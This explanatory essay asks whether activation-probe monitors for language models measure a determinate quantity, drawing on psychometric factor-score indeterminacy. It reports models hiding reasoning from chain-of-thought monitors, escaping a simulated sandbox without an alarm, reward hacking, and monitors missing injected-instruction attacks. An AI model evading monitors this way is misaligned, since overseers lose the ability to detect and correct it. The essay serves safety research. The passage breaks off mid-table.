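# Can a model's internal concept scores be determinate enough to support safety monitoring?

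## What an activation monitor reads and what it is taken to measure

An activation monitor is a small classifier attached to a large language model. It takes numbers that the model computes internally while processing a text, combines them into one score for a concept such as deception or harmful intent, and flags the text if the score passes a set level. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind uses on public versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Other researchers have built monitors to detect lying, refusals and cheating.

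Anyone who acts on such a score assumes that it measures something. Psychologists make a similar assumption when they turn exam marks or questionnaire answers into a score for intelligence or anxiety. Since 1928, specialists in psychological measurement have argued over a problem with this assumption. A statistical model can account for the test results perfectly and still not determine individual people's scores. If activation monitors have the same problem, a monitor could perform well on average and still give a reading that nobody can interpret in a particular case.

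### Activations and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that list one layer at a time, using information from earlier tokens. By the middle of the stack, the list for the word "bank" may differ depending on whether the sentence is about rivers or money. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and a large model has thousands of them for every token at every layer. No one assigns them meanings, and whatever they represent is a by-product of training the model to predict the next token.

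A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text, or of the model's behaviour, from the model's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. The method has changed little. Researchers collect texts with known labels, run them through the model, record the activations, and look for weights that make the weighted sum of the activations high for one label and low for the other.

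Kramár and colleagues record activations at one layer near the middle of the model. Their simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages these sums over the whole text. They choose the weights to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that is largest when the probe is confident and wrong.

The list of weights is called a direction, a term from geometry. A list of 4,000 activations can be treated as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a linear probe measures how far that point lies along one line through the space. A different set of weights would define a different line and give the same point a different number.

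### One reply, from activations to flag

Suppose a company wants to know whether its customer-service model deceives people. A customer asks about a refund, and the model replies that none is available. The monitor takes the activations for each token of the reply and averages them into one list, *h*. (With a linear probe it makes no difference whether the averaging comes before or after the weighting.) Real lists are very long, but three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic:

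- activations *h* = (0.8, −1.2, 2.0)
- direction *w* = (1.5, 0.5, 1.0)
- offset *b* = −1.0

To compute the score, *w·h + b*, the monitor multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and then adds the offset. Here that gives 1.2 − 0.6 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.6. If the company has set its threshold at 1.2, the monitor flags the reply. The offset moves every score by the same amount, so it never changes which of two replies scores higher.

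Many systems then convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 with a fixed S-shaped curve, which would turn 1.6 into about 0.83. That number can be read as a probability of deception only if about 83 in 100 replies with that score are deceptive, and the curve alone can't guarantee this.

The operator decides what happens after a flag. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that runs probes while a model generates text. One setting lets a probe stop the reply before the next token appears, and another runs the probe alongside generation without causing delay. Kramár and colleagues screen users' prompts and leave the model's replies for later work. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the cases in between to a full language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone,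 even though the language model handled fewer than a tenth of the cases.

### Ranking well and flagging well

Suppose the company tests its monitor on eight replies that people have already labelled as deceptive or honest. The three deceptive replies score 2.1, 1.6 and 0.4, and the five honest ones score 1.8, 0.7, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.2.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) grades the monitor without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a deceptive reply, scores above a randomly chosen negative one, here an honest reply, with ties counting half. The three deceptive replies and five honest ones make fifteen pairs. The deceptive reply at 2.1 scores higher in all five of its pairs, the one at 1.6 in four, and the one at 0.4 in three, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.8. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives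 1.

An operator, though, has to pick a threshold, and each choice trades missed deceptions against false alarms:

| Threshold | Deceptive replies caught | Honest replies flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags. The AUROC is 0.8 in every row because the scores are the same. One honest reply, at 1.8, scores higher than two of the three deceptions. The monitor therefore ranks only two of the fifteen pairs wrongly because of this reply, but a company that can't tolerate any false alarms must set the threshold above 1.8, and the monitor then misses those two deceptions.

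The same thing happens at full scale, sometimes drastically. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether monitors could predict when an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool result it had just read. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved. For other monitors in this test, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20.0% on new data. Gao had required at least 40 positive cases in advance and so treats this test as too small to settle much. But smaller gaps between ranking and flagging appear elsewhere in the paper. Monitors that combined activations with visible text reached AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two other benchmarks, and caught 64% and 72% of the positive cases at the 5% false-alarm setting.

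False alarms also become more likely when a monitor takes several readings during one task. Gao calculates that a harmless task with ten readings has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if each reading has a 5% chance and the readings are independent. A published false-positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is per reading, per reply or per task.

### Why developers want to read activations

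Activation monitors are attractive partly because they cost little to run. The model computes its activations anyway when it answers, so the probe is the only extra expense. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes performed about as well as monitors made from full language models, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

The more pressing reason is that the usual alternative is getting worse. Many current models write out a chain of thought, working through the problem in ordinary language, before they answer. Developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a report published on 2 December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had already recommended monitoring written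 reasoning but warned that the method was fragile. The AISI report found that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student around 40 minutes, and did so without writing any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before it was around 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use,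 without being told to.

Watching actions alone does not make up for the loss. AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only what they did. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure is for a pre-release version with its safeguards off and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful, particularly where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. It sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself. In September, *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,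 also expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor.

The main argument for probes is that reasoning a model never writes down must still happen in its activations. There is some evidence that these activations contain the relevant signals. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the AI research company Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by cheating at a task, and describes probes that detect it in real time.

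*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that methods for examining a model's internals are a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to compensate for losses of oversight elsewhere. Linear probes are the most mature of these methods, and developers have started to use them in products. AISI's summary of that work, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists human-interpretable internal representations among the features of today's systems that may not last. Developers may therefore come to rely on probe scores before anyone has established what the scores measure.

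### What the score stands for

There is little doubt about the score itself, because the same model computes the same activations from the same text, and the same probe then returns the same score. Computers round their results and may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can cause tiny differences, but these will rarely matter unless a score is almost exactly at the threshold. The refund reply will score 1.6 each time, but it may be unsettled what quantity that score is supposed to measure.

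A school tests its pupils in algebra, geometry and statistics, and finds that pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The teachers explain this by supposing that each pupil has some amount of mathematical ability, which raises all three marks, and that each mark also depends on things specific to that test. They can observe the marks and any total they compute from them, but not the ability. The ability is a latent variable, a quantity that people infer from things they can observe.

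An account of this kind can fit the marks perfectly and still allow many different lists of ability scores, one score per pupil, that are equally consistent with both the marks and the account. Anna may score higher than Ben on one list and lower on another.

Psychometricians call this indeterminacy. The teachers could know everything in their statistical account of the three papers and still have no grounds for preferring one list to another. This is a different problem from exams being noisy or this one being badly written.

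It helps to keep three questions about any score apart:

- Is the score repeatable?
- Does it track the concept it is named after?
- Is there one definite quantity for it to track?

The exam total is repeatable if a second marker gets the same figure from the same scripts. A repeatable total could still fail to track mathematical ability, for instance if the questions were so wordy that the marks mostly reflected reading speed. Even if the teachers fixed the wording, their definition of "mathematical ability" might still not determine a single list of scores.

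Making an activation monitor's score repeatable is easier than establishing that it tracks its concept, and most research on probes is about the latter. The usual evidence is a high AUROC on labelled examples, but a probe can achieve this by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept in those examples. Early truth probes seem to have done so. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann found them failing on changes as simple as negating a sentence. Gao points out that a model's activations follow entirely from its input, so someone with the full input and unlimited analytical power could predict the outcome at least as well without them. A probe that predicts well is useful, but its accuracy does not prove that it has found a hidden intention.

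Labelled tests are much less useful for determining whether there is one definite quantity to measure. Suppose two quantities could both reasonably be called "deception", and both match every label the company has collected. The monitor's AUROC will be the same whichever one it is supposed to measure. But the refund reply could still score well above the threshold on one and well below it on the other. Computing the 1.6 more precisely would not help whoever has to decide what to do about the flag.

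We don't yet know whether anything like this happens with activations. No published work appears to apply the psychometric argument in full to activation monitors, and it may not carry over, because people train probes on labelled examples, whereas the teachers in the exam story never had a label for ability. Labels might remove the problem or only narrow it. To find out, we need to know where the freedom in the exam scores comes from and how large it can be.

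## How one statistical model allows many sets of scores

Suppose the school adds three more papers, so each pupil now sits six. The teachers still think one ability lies behind all the marks, and they want to state this precisely enough to check it. In 1904 Charles Spearman tried to do the same for school marks and a supposed general intelligence, and factor analysis grew out of that work.

### The factor model

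The teachers first put the marks on a common scale, so that each paper has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A mark of 0.75 is then three quarters of a standard deviation above average. For paper *j*, the factor model is

*xⱼ = λⱼξ + εⱼ*

*xⱼ* is a pupil's mark on paper *j*, and *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) is the pupil's ability, the latent variable. The loading *λⱼ* is the weight of ability in that mark. The residual *εⱼ* is everything else that affected the mark, such as a favourite topic or a bad morning. Stacking the six equations gives the usual compact form, *x = Λξ + ε*, where Λ holds all the loadings. If a set of tests draws on several abilities, *ξ* becomes a list too.

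The equation alone would be compatible with anything, since a residual can absorb whatever is left over. The content comes from the assumptions:

- Ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This only fixes the units, because ability has no natural ones.
- The residuals have a mean of 0 and are uncorrelated with ability.
- The residuals are uncorrelated with one another.

The last assumption means that ability accounts for everything the papers have in common. In *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, Johnson (2014) traces it to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that correlated events should have a shared cause. Many treatments also assume that ability and the residuals follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) points out that the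 results below mostly do not need this assumption.

Under these assumptions, the correlation between any two papers must equal the product of their loadings, which the teachers can check. If every loading is 0.5, each of the fifteen pairs among the six papers must correlate at 0.25. If they all do, the factor model fits perfectly. Ability then accounts for a quarter of the variance in each paper, and the residual accounts for the rest.

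### Nothing left to estimate

A real school would estimate the loadings from a few hundred pupils and get them slightly wrong. To exclude such errors, we assume the teachers have unlimited pupils and know the exact correlations and loadings.

In *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* (1994), Steiger distinguishes three ways in which a factor analysis can lack a unique answer, and complains that authors who favour the method usually leave out at least one. One way is that the residual variances may not be unique. For instance, with only two tests and one factor, different values always fit equally well. With six tests and one factor, this problem almost certainly won't arise.

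The axes may not be unique either. If a battery of tests draws on two abilities, say verbal and numerical, an analyst can rotate the two axes and get a different table of loadings that reproduces the same correlations. Analysts use a rule to choose the angle. With a single ability there is no angle to choose, although an analyst could still reverse the scale so that high scores meant low ability.

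Even after these problems are settled, the individual scores are still not unique. Johnson notes that people often confuse this more fundamental problem with the problem of the axes. Anyone who has the pupils' scores on one pair of axes can calculate their scores on the other pair, but two valid lists of ability scores for the same pupils need not be related in this way.

Testing more pupils would not help, because the indeterminacy exists in the whole population. The usual diagnostics would not reveal it either, because it has no effect on a factor model's parameter estimates, standard errors or fit indices (Rigdon, Becker and Sarstedt, 2019). A researcher could therefore meet a journal's normal requirements and never come across it. Waller (2023) writes in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy* that few textbooks mention the problem and many researchers have never heard of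 it.

### The best prediction from the marks

The teachers can work out which weighted sum of the six marks comes closest to ability, even though they have no ability scores to compare it with. The calculation needs only each paper's correlation with ability, which under the factor model is the paper's loading.

All six papers have the same loading, so they should get the same weight, and only its size is in question. Call the total of the six standardised marks *T*. Its covariance with ability (the correlation before dividing by the standard deviations) is 6 × 0.5 = 3. Its variance is the sum of six variances of 1 and thirty covariances of 0.25, which is 13.5. The weight that makes the average squared error as small as possible is the covariance divided by the variance, 3/13.5, or 2/9. The best linear prediction of ability is therefore

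*ξ̂ = (2/9)T*

Anna, who scored 0.75 on every paper, has a total of 4.5 and a predicted ability of 1.0. When the loadings differ, the same reasoning gives *ξ̂ = ΛᵀΣ⁻¹x*, where Σ is the table of correlations between the papers and ᵀ turns the column of loadings into a row. Papers with higher loadings get more weight.

The error in this prediction, *ξ − ξ̂*, is uncorrelated with every one of the papers. If it were correlated with the geometry mark, say, the teachers could improve the prediction by changing the weight on geometry, and the weights would not have been the best ones. Because *ξ̂* consists only of marks, the error is uncorrelated with *ξ̂* as well, and the variance of ability splits cleanly into two parts:

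*1 = variance of ξ̂ + variance of the error*

The variance of *ξ̂* is the determinacy, *ρ²* (rho squared), which is the share of ability's variance that the best linear prediction accounts for. For the six papers it is (2/9)² × 13.5 = 0.667, so the prediction error has a variance of 0.333 and a standard deviation of 0.577. The correlation between the prediction and ability is the square root of 0.667, about 0.82.

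With one factor, even if the loadings are unequal, *ρ² = S/(1 + S)*, where *S* is the sum of *λ²/(1 − λ²)* over all the papers. In the example each paper contributes 0.25/0.75, so *S* is 2 and *ρ²* is 2/3. Johnson uses four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which give a *ρ²* of 0.74.

When the loadings are equal, *ρ²* equals coefficient alpha, which psychologists routinely report as the reliability of a test. *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* (Ward, 1986) shows this for repeated measurements of the same people. It also recommends at least six to eight items for a scale built by factor analysis, so the school's six papers are at the lower end of that range.

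### Why the prediction cannot be the ability

Psychologists who need a number for each person, for example to choose among job applicants or treatments, usually use something close to *ξ̂* as the ability score. *Score Predictor Factor Analysis* (2019) calls such numbers "predictors", on the grounds that it would be odd to speak of "estimating" scores that are not uniquely defined.

But *ξ̂* does not satisfy the factor model. Its variance is 0.667, while ability has a variance of 1. If *ξ̂* is rescaled to a variance of 1, it correlates with each paper at 0.61 instead of matching the loading of 0.5. If the teachers subtract 0.5 × the original *ξ̂* from each mark, the six remainders correlate with *ξ̂* at 0.25 and with one another at −0.125, when these correlations should all be zero under the model.

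No other weighted sum of the marks would do better. The factor model needs seven mutually uncorrelated quantities, ability and six residuals, each with some variance. At most six weighted sums of the six marks can be mutually uncorrelated, so at least one of the seven quantities must contain something that is not in the marks. Johnson proves this for any number of tests and factors, and concludes that a linear model can have either a common cause that accounts for all the correlations or scores that the data determine, but not both.

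An analyst who is not looking for common causes can define the score as a weighted sum and accept correlated remainders. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, does this, so its scores are determinate. An activation monitor's reading, such as the refund reply's 1.6, is determinate in the same way.

### Guttman's construction

Edwin Wilson, a mathematician who reviewed Spearman's book on intelligence in 1928, noticed that many different sets of scores could serve as Spearman's general factor. In the 1930s H. T. H. Piaggio split the factor into a determinate part and an indeterminate part, and in 1955 Louis Guttman extended the result to any number of correlated factors. With one factor, Guttman's recipe is short:

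*ξ′ = ξ̂ + √(1 − ρ²) · s*

The second term is the arbitrary part, because the teachers can choose as *s* any variable that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with all six papers. They then define each residual as what remains of the mark, *ε′ⱼ = xⱼ − λⱼξ′*.

It takes only a few lines to check that the new scores satisfy the whole factor model:

- Each mark equals *λⱼξ′ + ε′ⱼ*, because that is how the teachers defined the residual.
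- The variance of *ξ′* is *ρ² + (1 − ρ²)* = 1, since the two parts are uncorrelated.
- The correlation of *ξ′* with paper *j* is *λⱼ*. The arbitrary part adds nothing to it, and *ξ̂* has the same covariance with the paper as ability does, because the prediction error is uncorrelated with the paper.
- The covariance of *ε′ⱼ* with *ξ′* is therefore *λⱼ − λⱼ × 1* = 0.
- The covariance of two residuals is the correlation between their papers minus the product of the loadings. In the example that is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

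Nothing in this check depends on what *s* is. The teachers could toss a coin for every pupil and set *s* to 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The resulting list would have the right variance, the right loadings and uncorrelated residuals, and a third of the variance in "ability" would come from the coin. (An analyst who also insists on normal distributions would have to swap the coin for random draws from a bell curve, but there are infinitely many of those too.)

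The recipe also produces every valid list. The correlations between any valid list of ability scores and the papers must equal the loadings, so every list has the same best prediction *ξ̂*, and the remainder must be uncorrelated with the papers and have a variance of 1 − *ρ²*. If pupils really have some amount of mathematical ability, and the factor model is right about it, then their real scores are one of these lists, but we can't tell which one from the marks. Waller calls the lists "mathematically exchangeable" and has published software that demonstrates this. According to R Documentation's *Understanding Factor Score Indeterminacy with Finite Dimensional Vector Spaces*, a user enters a table of loadings and gets back a set of test marks and several sets of factor scores, each of which fits perfectly.

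Reversing the sign of every draw gives another valid list, because if *s* meets the conditions then −*s* does too. Here are three pupils on one list and on its mirror image, with draws chosen for illustration:

| Pupil | Prediction *ξ̂* | Draw *s* | Score in one valid set | Score in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.87 | 0.13 |
| Ben | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Carla | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.48 | −0.72 |

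Anna's draw of 1.5, multiplied by 0.577, moves her score up or down by 0.87. On one list she is among the most able pupils in the school and far ahead of Ben, while on the other she is close to average and behind him. Both lists account for her marks exactly. Each mark of 0.75 is either 0.5 × 1.87 with a residual of −0.18, or 0.5 × 0.13 with a residual of 0.68. Neither residual is unusual when residuals have a standard deviation of 0.87. So Anna was either a very able pupil who did a little worse than expected on all six papers, or an ordinary one who did better than expected on all six.

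The requirement that *s* be uncorrelated with the papers applies to the whole list and puts almost no limit on a single pupil's value. That is why averages and correlations can be exact while Anna's own score is undetermined. Large values are uncommon, though. If the arbitrary part follows a normal distribution, 95% of pupils have scores within 1.13 points of their predictions. When the distribution's shape is unknown, Johnson suggests Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any shape. It puts at least 95% of pupils within 2.58 points of their predictions (4.47 standard deviations of the arbitrary part). Most of the school lies between −2 and 2, so this bound rules out very little.

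Relaxing the assumptions doesn't help much either. Johnson observes that Guttman's theorem holds even if the residuals are correlated with one another, as long as they are uncorrelated with the factors.

### How far apart two valid sets can be

Any two valid lists share the prediction *ξ̂* and differ only in their draws. The correlation between the lists is therefore *ρ²* plus (1 − *ρ²*) times the correlation between the two sets of draws. If the teachers make the draws independently, the lists correlate at *ρ²*, or 0.667. The lowest possible value comes from a list and its mirror image, whose draws correlate at −1:

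*γ = ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1*

This is the minimum correlation, gamma, which some authors call Guttman's index. It is 0.333 for the six papers. Every valid list has a mirror image, so no list correlates well with all the others.

At a correlation of 0.333, reversals like Anna and Ben's are common. If the scores on the two lists are jointly normal, the share of pupil pairs whose order is reversed equals the angle whose cosine is *γ*, divided by 180°. Here the angle is about 70.5°, so 39% of pairs are reversed. If the two lists were completely unrelated, 50% of pairs would be reversed.

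Peeters shows the same thing geometrically. Statisticians can draw each variable as an arrow, with the cosine of the angle between two arrows equal to the correlation between the variables. Every valid set of ability scores correlates with *ξ̂* at *ρ*, so the arrows for these sets all make the same angle with the arrow for *ξ̂*. They therefore lie on the surface of a cone, with *ξ̂* along its axis. A list of scores and its mirror image are on opposite sides. For the six papers, the surface is about 35° from the axis, so opposite sides are about 70.5° apart. The Personality Project, which documents software for psychologists, uses an image from Waller and Stanley Mulaik: an ice-cream cone with a chopstick down the middle for *ξ̂* and straws along the edge for the valid sets of scores. If the cone is wide enough, two valid sets can be negatively correlated.

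When determinacy falls to 0.5, two valid sets of scores can be completely uncorrelated, because the surface of the cone is then 45° from its axis and opposite sides are at right angles. The school's original three papers would have had this determinacy if each had a loading of 0.5. The prediction would still have correlated with ability at 0.71, which many researchers would be pleased with. Ward gives an equivalent case with two measurements that correlate at one third, where the minimum correlation between valid sets of scores is zero.

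When the squared correlation between prediction and factor is below 0.5, the minimum correlation is negative, so a pupil's high score on one list would tend to go with a low score on another. The R documentation page *EFA_SCORES* describes minimum correlations near zero as "distressing" and negative ones as "disastrous". Johnson thinks negative values may not be rare. Many correlations in intelligence research are between 0.3 and 0.6, and if the correlation between prediction and factor is also in that range, the minimum correlation is between −0.82 and −0.28.

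Carefully built questionnaires do much better, but two valid sets of scores can differ more than a label like "excellent" suggests. *Psychometric validation of the Loyola Generativity Scale in Chilean teachers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.892, 0.908 and 0.929 between its three factors and their predicted scores, and classes anything above 0.90 as excellent. For the best of the three, *ρ²* is 0.863 and the minimum correlation is 0.73. If the scores are normally distributed, two valid sets of scores on that factor could put nearly a quarter of all pairs of teachers in opposite orders. For the weakest factor, the minimum correlation is 0.59. Higher loadings and additional tests of the same kind raise both *ρ²* and the minimum correlation.

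Gamma does not capture every way in which valid sets of scores can differ. Johnson compares two sets for the four-test example, one with a symmetric arbitrary part and one with a heavily skewed arbitrary part. The skewed set has a small group of pupils with exceptional ability and no similar group at the bottom, while the symmetric set has no such imbalance. Both sets fit the same test results with the same loadings, so the factor model cannot show whether a distinct group of exceptional pupils exists, even when every correlation is known exactly.

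### Correlations with anything outside the tests

Researchers often care less about the scores themselves than about what they correlate with. The teachers might want to know how strongly mathematical ability is related to success in physics. They can measure the standardised physics mark, *y*, and its correlation with each of the six mathematics papers, but the correlation between *y* and ability still has no single value.

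Suppose the covariance between *y* and the prediction *ξ̂* is 0.4, and that adding the separate papers to *ξ̂* doesn't improve a weighted-sum prediction of *y*. The best such prediction of *y* from the papers is then (0.4/0.667) × *ξ̂*, or 0.6*ξ̂*. It accounts for 0.36 × 0.667 = 0.24 of the variance in *y*. The rest of *y*, with variance 0.76, is uncorrelated with the mathematics marks, so it can be used to construct *s*.

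For any valid list, the correlation with *y* is

*0.4 + √(1 − ρ²) × (covariance of s with y)*

Because *s* is uncorrelated with the papers, it can be related only to the part of *y* that the papers leave unexplained, which has a standard deviation of √0.76, about 0.87. The covariance of *s* with *y* can therefore be anything from −0.87 to 0.87. Multiplying 0.87 by 0.577 gives 0.50, so the correlation between mathematical ability and physics can lie anywhere between about −0.10 and 0.90. The teachers would reach the upper end by using each pupil's unexplained physics performance as the draw, and the lower end by reversing its sign.

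Steiger (1979), in *The Relationship between External Variables and Common Factors*, proved a theorem that gives this range for any common factor and any variable outside the battery. The calculation is still in use, and RDocumentation lists a function for it. By this theorem, even if shoe size has no correlation with any of the six papers, its correlation with mathematical ability can be anything from −0.58 to 0.58.

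Most researchers would put the correlation between ability and physics at 0.6. This figure assumes that physics is related to the mathematics papers only through ability, so that *y* is uncorrelated with all six residuals. On lists where ability correlates with physics at 0.90 or −0.10, the residuals also correlate with physics. The assumption may be sensible, but it is not part of the original factor model, and the teachers cannot test it because they have never observed the residuals.

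The teachers could add physics to the model as a seventh paper. Its correlation with ability would then be a loading, equal to 0.6 if the enlarged factor model fitted. The determinacy would rise from 0.67 to 0.72 and the minimum correlation from 0.33 to 0.44, so there would still be infinitely many valid lists of scores. The teachers would also be measuring something different, because the factor would now be whatever the six mathematics papers and the physics paper have in common.

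## What psychometricians concluded from indeterminate scores

Psychometricians have mostly agreed on the algebra that gives Anna a score of 1.87 on one list and 0.13 on another, but for almost a century they have argued about what a school may say about her based on those scores.

### The argument from 1928 to 1996

Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man* (1927) brought together two decades of work on general intelligence, or *g*. Wilson's 1928 review of the book began the dispute, and both men published more on it, including Spearman's "The uniqueness of 'g'". Piaggio found a possible way out by showing, according to Peeters, that the arbitrary part of the factor vanishes as the number of tests of *g* grows to infinity. Much of the later argument is about whether anyone is entitled to rely on that result.

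*Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's* (Steiger, 1979) describes how the early discussion of indeterminacy faded while researchers were developing and popularising factor analysis with several factors. Guttman's 1955 paper discussed the problem philosophically as well as mathematically, but according to Peeters there was again little discussion in the 1960s. Peter Schönemann and Ming-Mei Wang reopened the question in the early 1970s, and Steiger found strong parallels between the new arguments and those of the 1930s.

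In the 1980s the statistician David Bartholomew proposed treating the indeterminacy of scores as ordinary statistical uncertainty. Michael Maraun rejected this in 1996, in the lead article of a special issue of *Multivariate Behavioral Research*. The commentaries often conflicted sharply, and Peeters describes them as the last inclusive treatment of the subject in the psychometric literature.

### Many variables qualify as the factor

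Guttman, Schönemann and Maraun all accepted that many different sets of scores are equally valid. The teachers have never observed mathematical ability. They defined it as whatever satisfies the equations of the factor model, and both of Anna's lists satisfy them. So on this view, it is a mistake to ask which list contains the real scores.

Naming the factor does not resolve the indeterminacy. Analysts usually choose a name from the tests with high loadings, and the loadings are the same for every valid list of scores. Peeters therefore concludes that the loadings can't strictly settle what a factor means, and complains that many psychologists commit the "nominal fallacy" of thinking that naming something explains it or shows that it exists.

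Johnson connects this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that rival theories can imply exactly the same observations and differ only in some extra "trumped-up matter, or stuffing". In factor analysis, the stuffing is the arbitrary part of the score, and anyone who posits a common cause has to accept some of it.

A realist will object that this takes a mathematical trick too seriously. The teachers can build a valid list out of coin tosses, but nobody believes that a third of the variation in mathematical ability comes from coins. Pupils presumably have some real amount of ability, however many other valid lists can be constructed. Peeters notes that much of the classic literature assumed that one of the valid lists was the true one.

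The reply to the realist's objection is that the teachers can rule out the coins only by using outside knowledge of ability, which concedes that the factor model did not specify it. Some of the other candidates are also much harder to dismiss. For example, the arbitrary part could be the portion of each pupil's physics performance that the mathematics papers don't predict, and a teacher might well think this belongs in mathematical ability. The reply is good, but it establishes something only about the factor model and doesn't show that pupils have no definite ability.

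Someone who holds this view strictly can say very little about one pupil, because a statement is safe only if it is true on every valid list. Statements about the loadings and the variance of ability qualify, but those describe the whole school. Little about Anna qualifies beyond her marks. The teachers could not say that she is better at mathematics than Ben, or even that she is above average, because each claim is false on some valid list.

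### One unknown value

Bartholomew thought psychometricians had created much of the difficulty by treating ability as an unknown constant to solve for, when they should have treated it as a random variable. Before the exam, the teachers have only the bell curve they assume for the whole school. Once they see Anna's marks, they can use Bayes' theorem to work out a narrower distribution for her, called the posterior. With the six papers, the posterior is centred on her predicted score of 1.0 and has a standard deviation of 0.577.

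Given Anna's marks, there is a 95% chance that her ability is between −0.13 and 2.13, and a 96% chance that it is above average. If the errors for different pupils are independent, there is a 73% chance that she is more able than Ben, whose predicted score is 0.5. These probabilities are frequencies. For example, among pairs of pupils with the same marks as Anna and Ben, the one with Anna's marks is more able in 73% of cases.

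In some applications this is plainly the right way to think. Steiger's 1994 paper uses the example of house fires, where the number of fire engines sent is correlated with the cost of the damage because big fires cause both. An analyst who had only the fire brigade's records could treat the size of the fire as a latent variable and would be uncertain about its value in any particular case. But each fire had a size, and someone could have measured the burnt floor area. The analyst is uncertain about a quantity that people can describe without mentioning factor analysis.

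It is less clear what would count as directly observing Anna's mathematical ability. The two camps are closer than they sound, because the teachers can get a valid list of scores by drawing one value at random from each pupil's posterior, which is Guttman's construction with draws from a bell curve. Guttman and Bartholomew could agree on every number and still disagree about whether one of the possible lists is special.

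Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that researchers should report the uncertainty, but denies that this solves the problem, for two reasons. First, the centre of the posterior is not itself a factor, because predicted scores vary less than ability is supposed to. Second, as long as the posterior is wide, there are infinitely many ways to score the same people, and some quite plausible ones give them very different scores.

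The first reason seems weak. Good predictions nearly always vary less than what they predict, and a forecaster whose predictions are less extreme than the actual weather has not made a conceptual error. Bartholomew can say the same about predicted ability. The second reason is stronger, although Bartholomew could answer that a wide posterior means only that the teachers don't know much yet. But that answer requires a fact they don't yet know, and the factor model can't provide one.

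The probabilities also depend on an assumption, because the marks fix the centre and average width of the posteriors but not their shape. If ability were distributed as it is on the coin-toss list, Anna's score would be either 1.58 or 0.42, with equal probability. Her chance of scoring above 1.8 would be zero, whereas under the bell curve it is about one in twelve.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) partly support Bartholomew but also give a reason for caution. They argue that interpreting latent variable models consistently requires taking the latent variables to be real. They also argue that a latent variable can cause test results, but that in models of differences between people this causal relation does not apply to the individual. Ability might explain why some pupils get better marks than others without the factor model describing anything that happens in Anna's head during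 the geometry paper. To make claims about that, researchers would have to model the processes within a person explicitly.

If the teachers are merely uncertain about Anna, more evidence should help, and the natural evidence to collect is more mathematics papers.

### A test with no last question

Roderick McDonald and Stanley Mulaik made those further papers part of the definition. In *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* (McDonald, 2003), an attribute such as mathematical ability corresponds to an unlimited set of questions of a given kind, called a domain. A person's standing on the attribute is a function of how they would do on all of those questions. The six papers are a small selection from the domain, and Anna's result on them estimates how she would do on the whole domain.

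Piaggio's discovery is what makes this attractive. If every further paper also has a loading of 0.5 and fits the same factor model, the determinacy with *n* papers is *n*/(*n* + 3), which approaches 1 as *n* increases. The last column of this table assumes that scores are normally distributed:

| Number of papers | Determinacy | Minimum correlation | Pairs of pupils that two valid lists can put in opposite orders |
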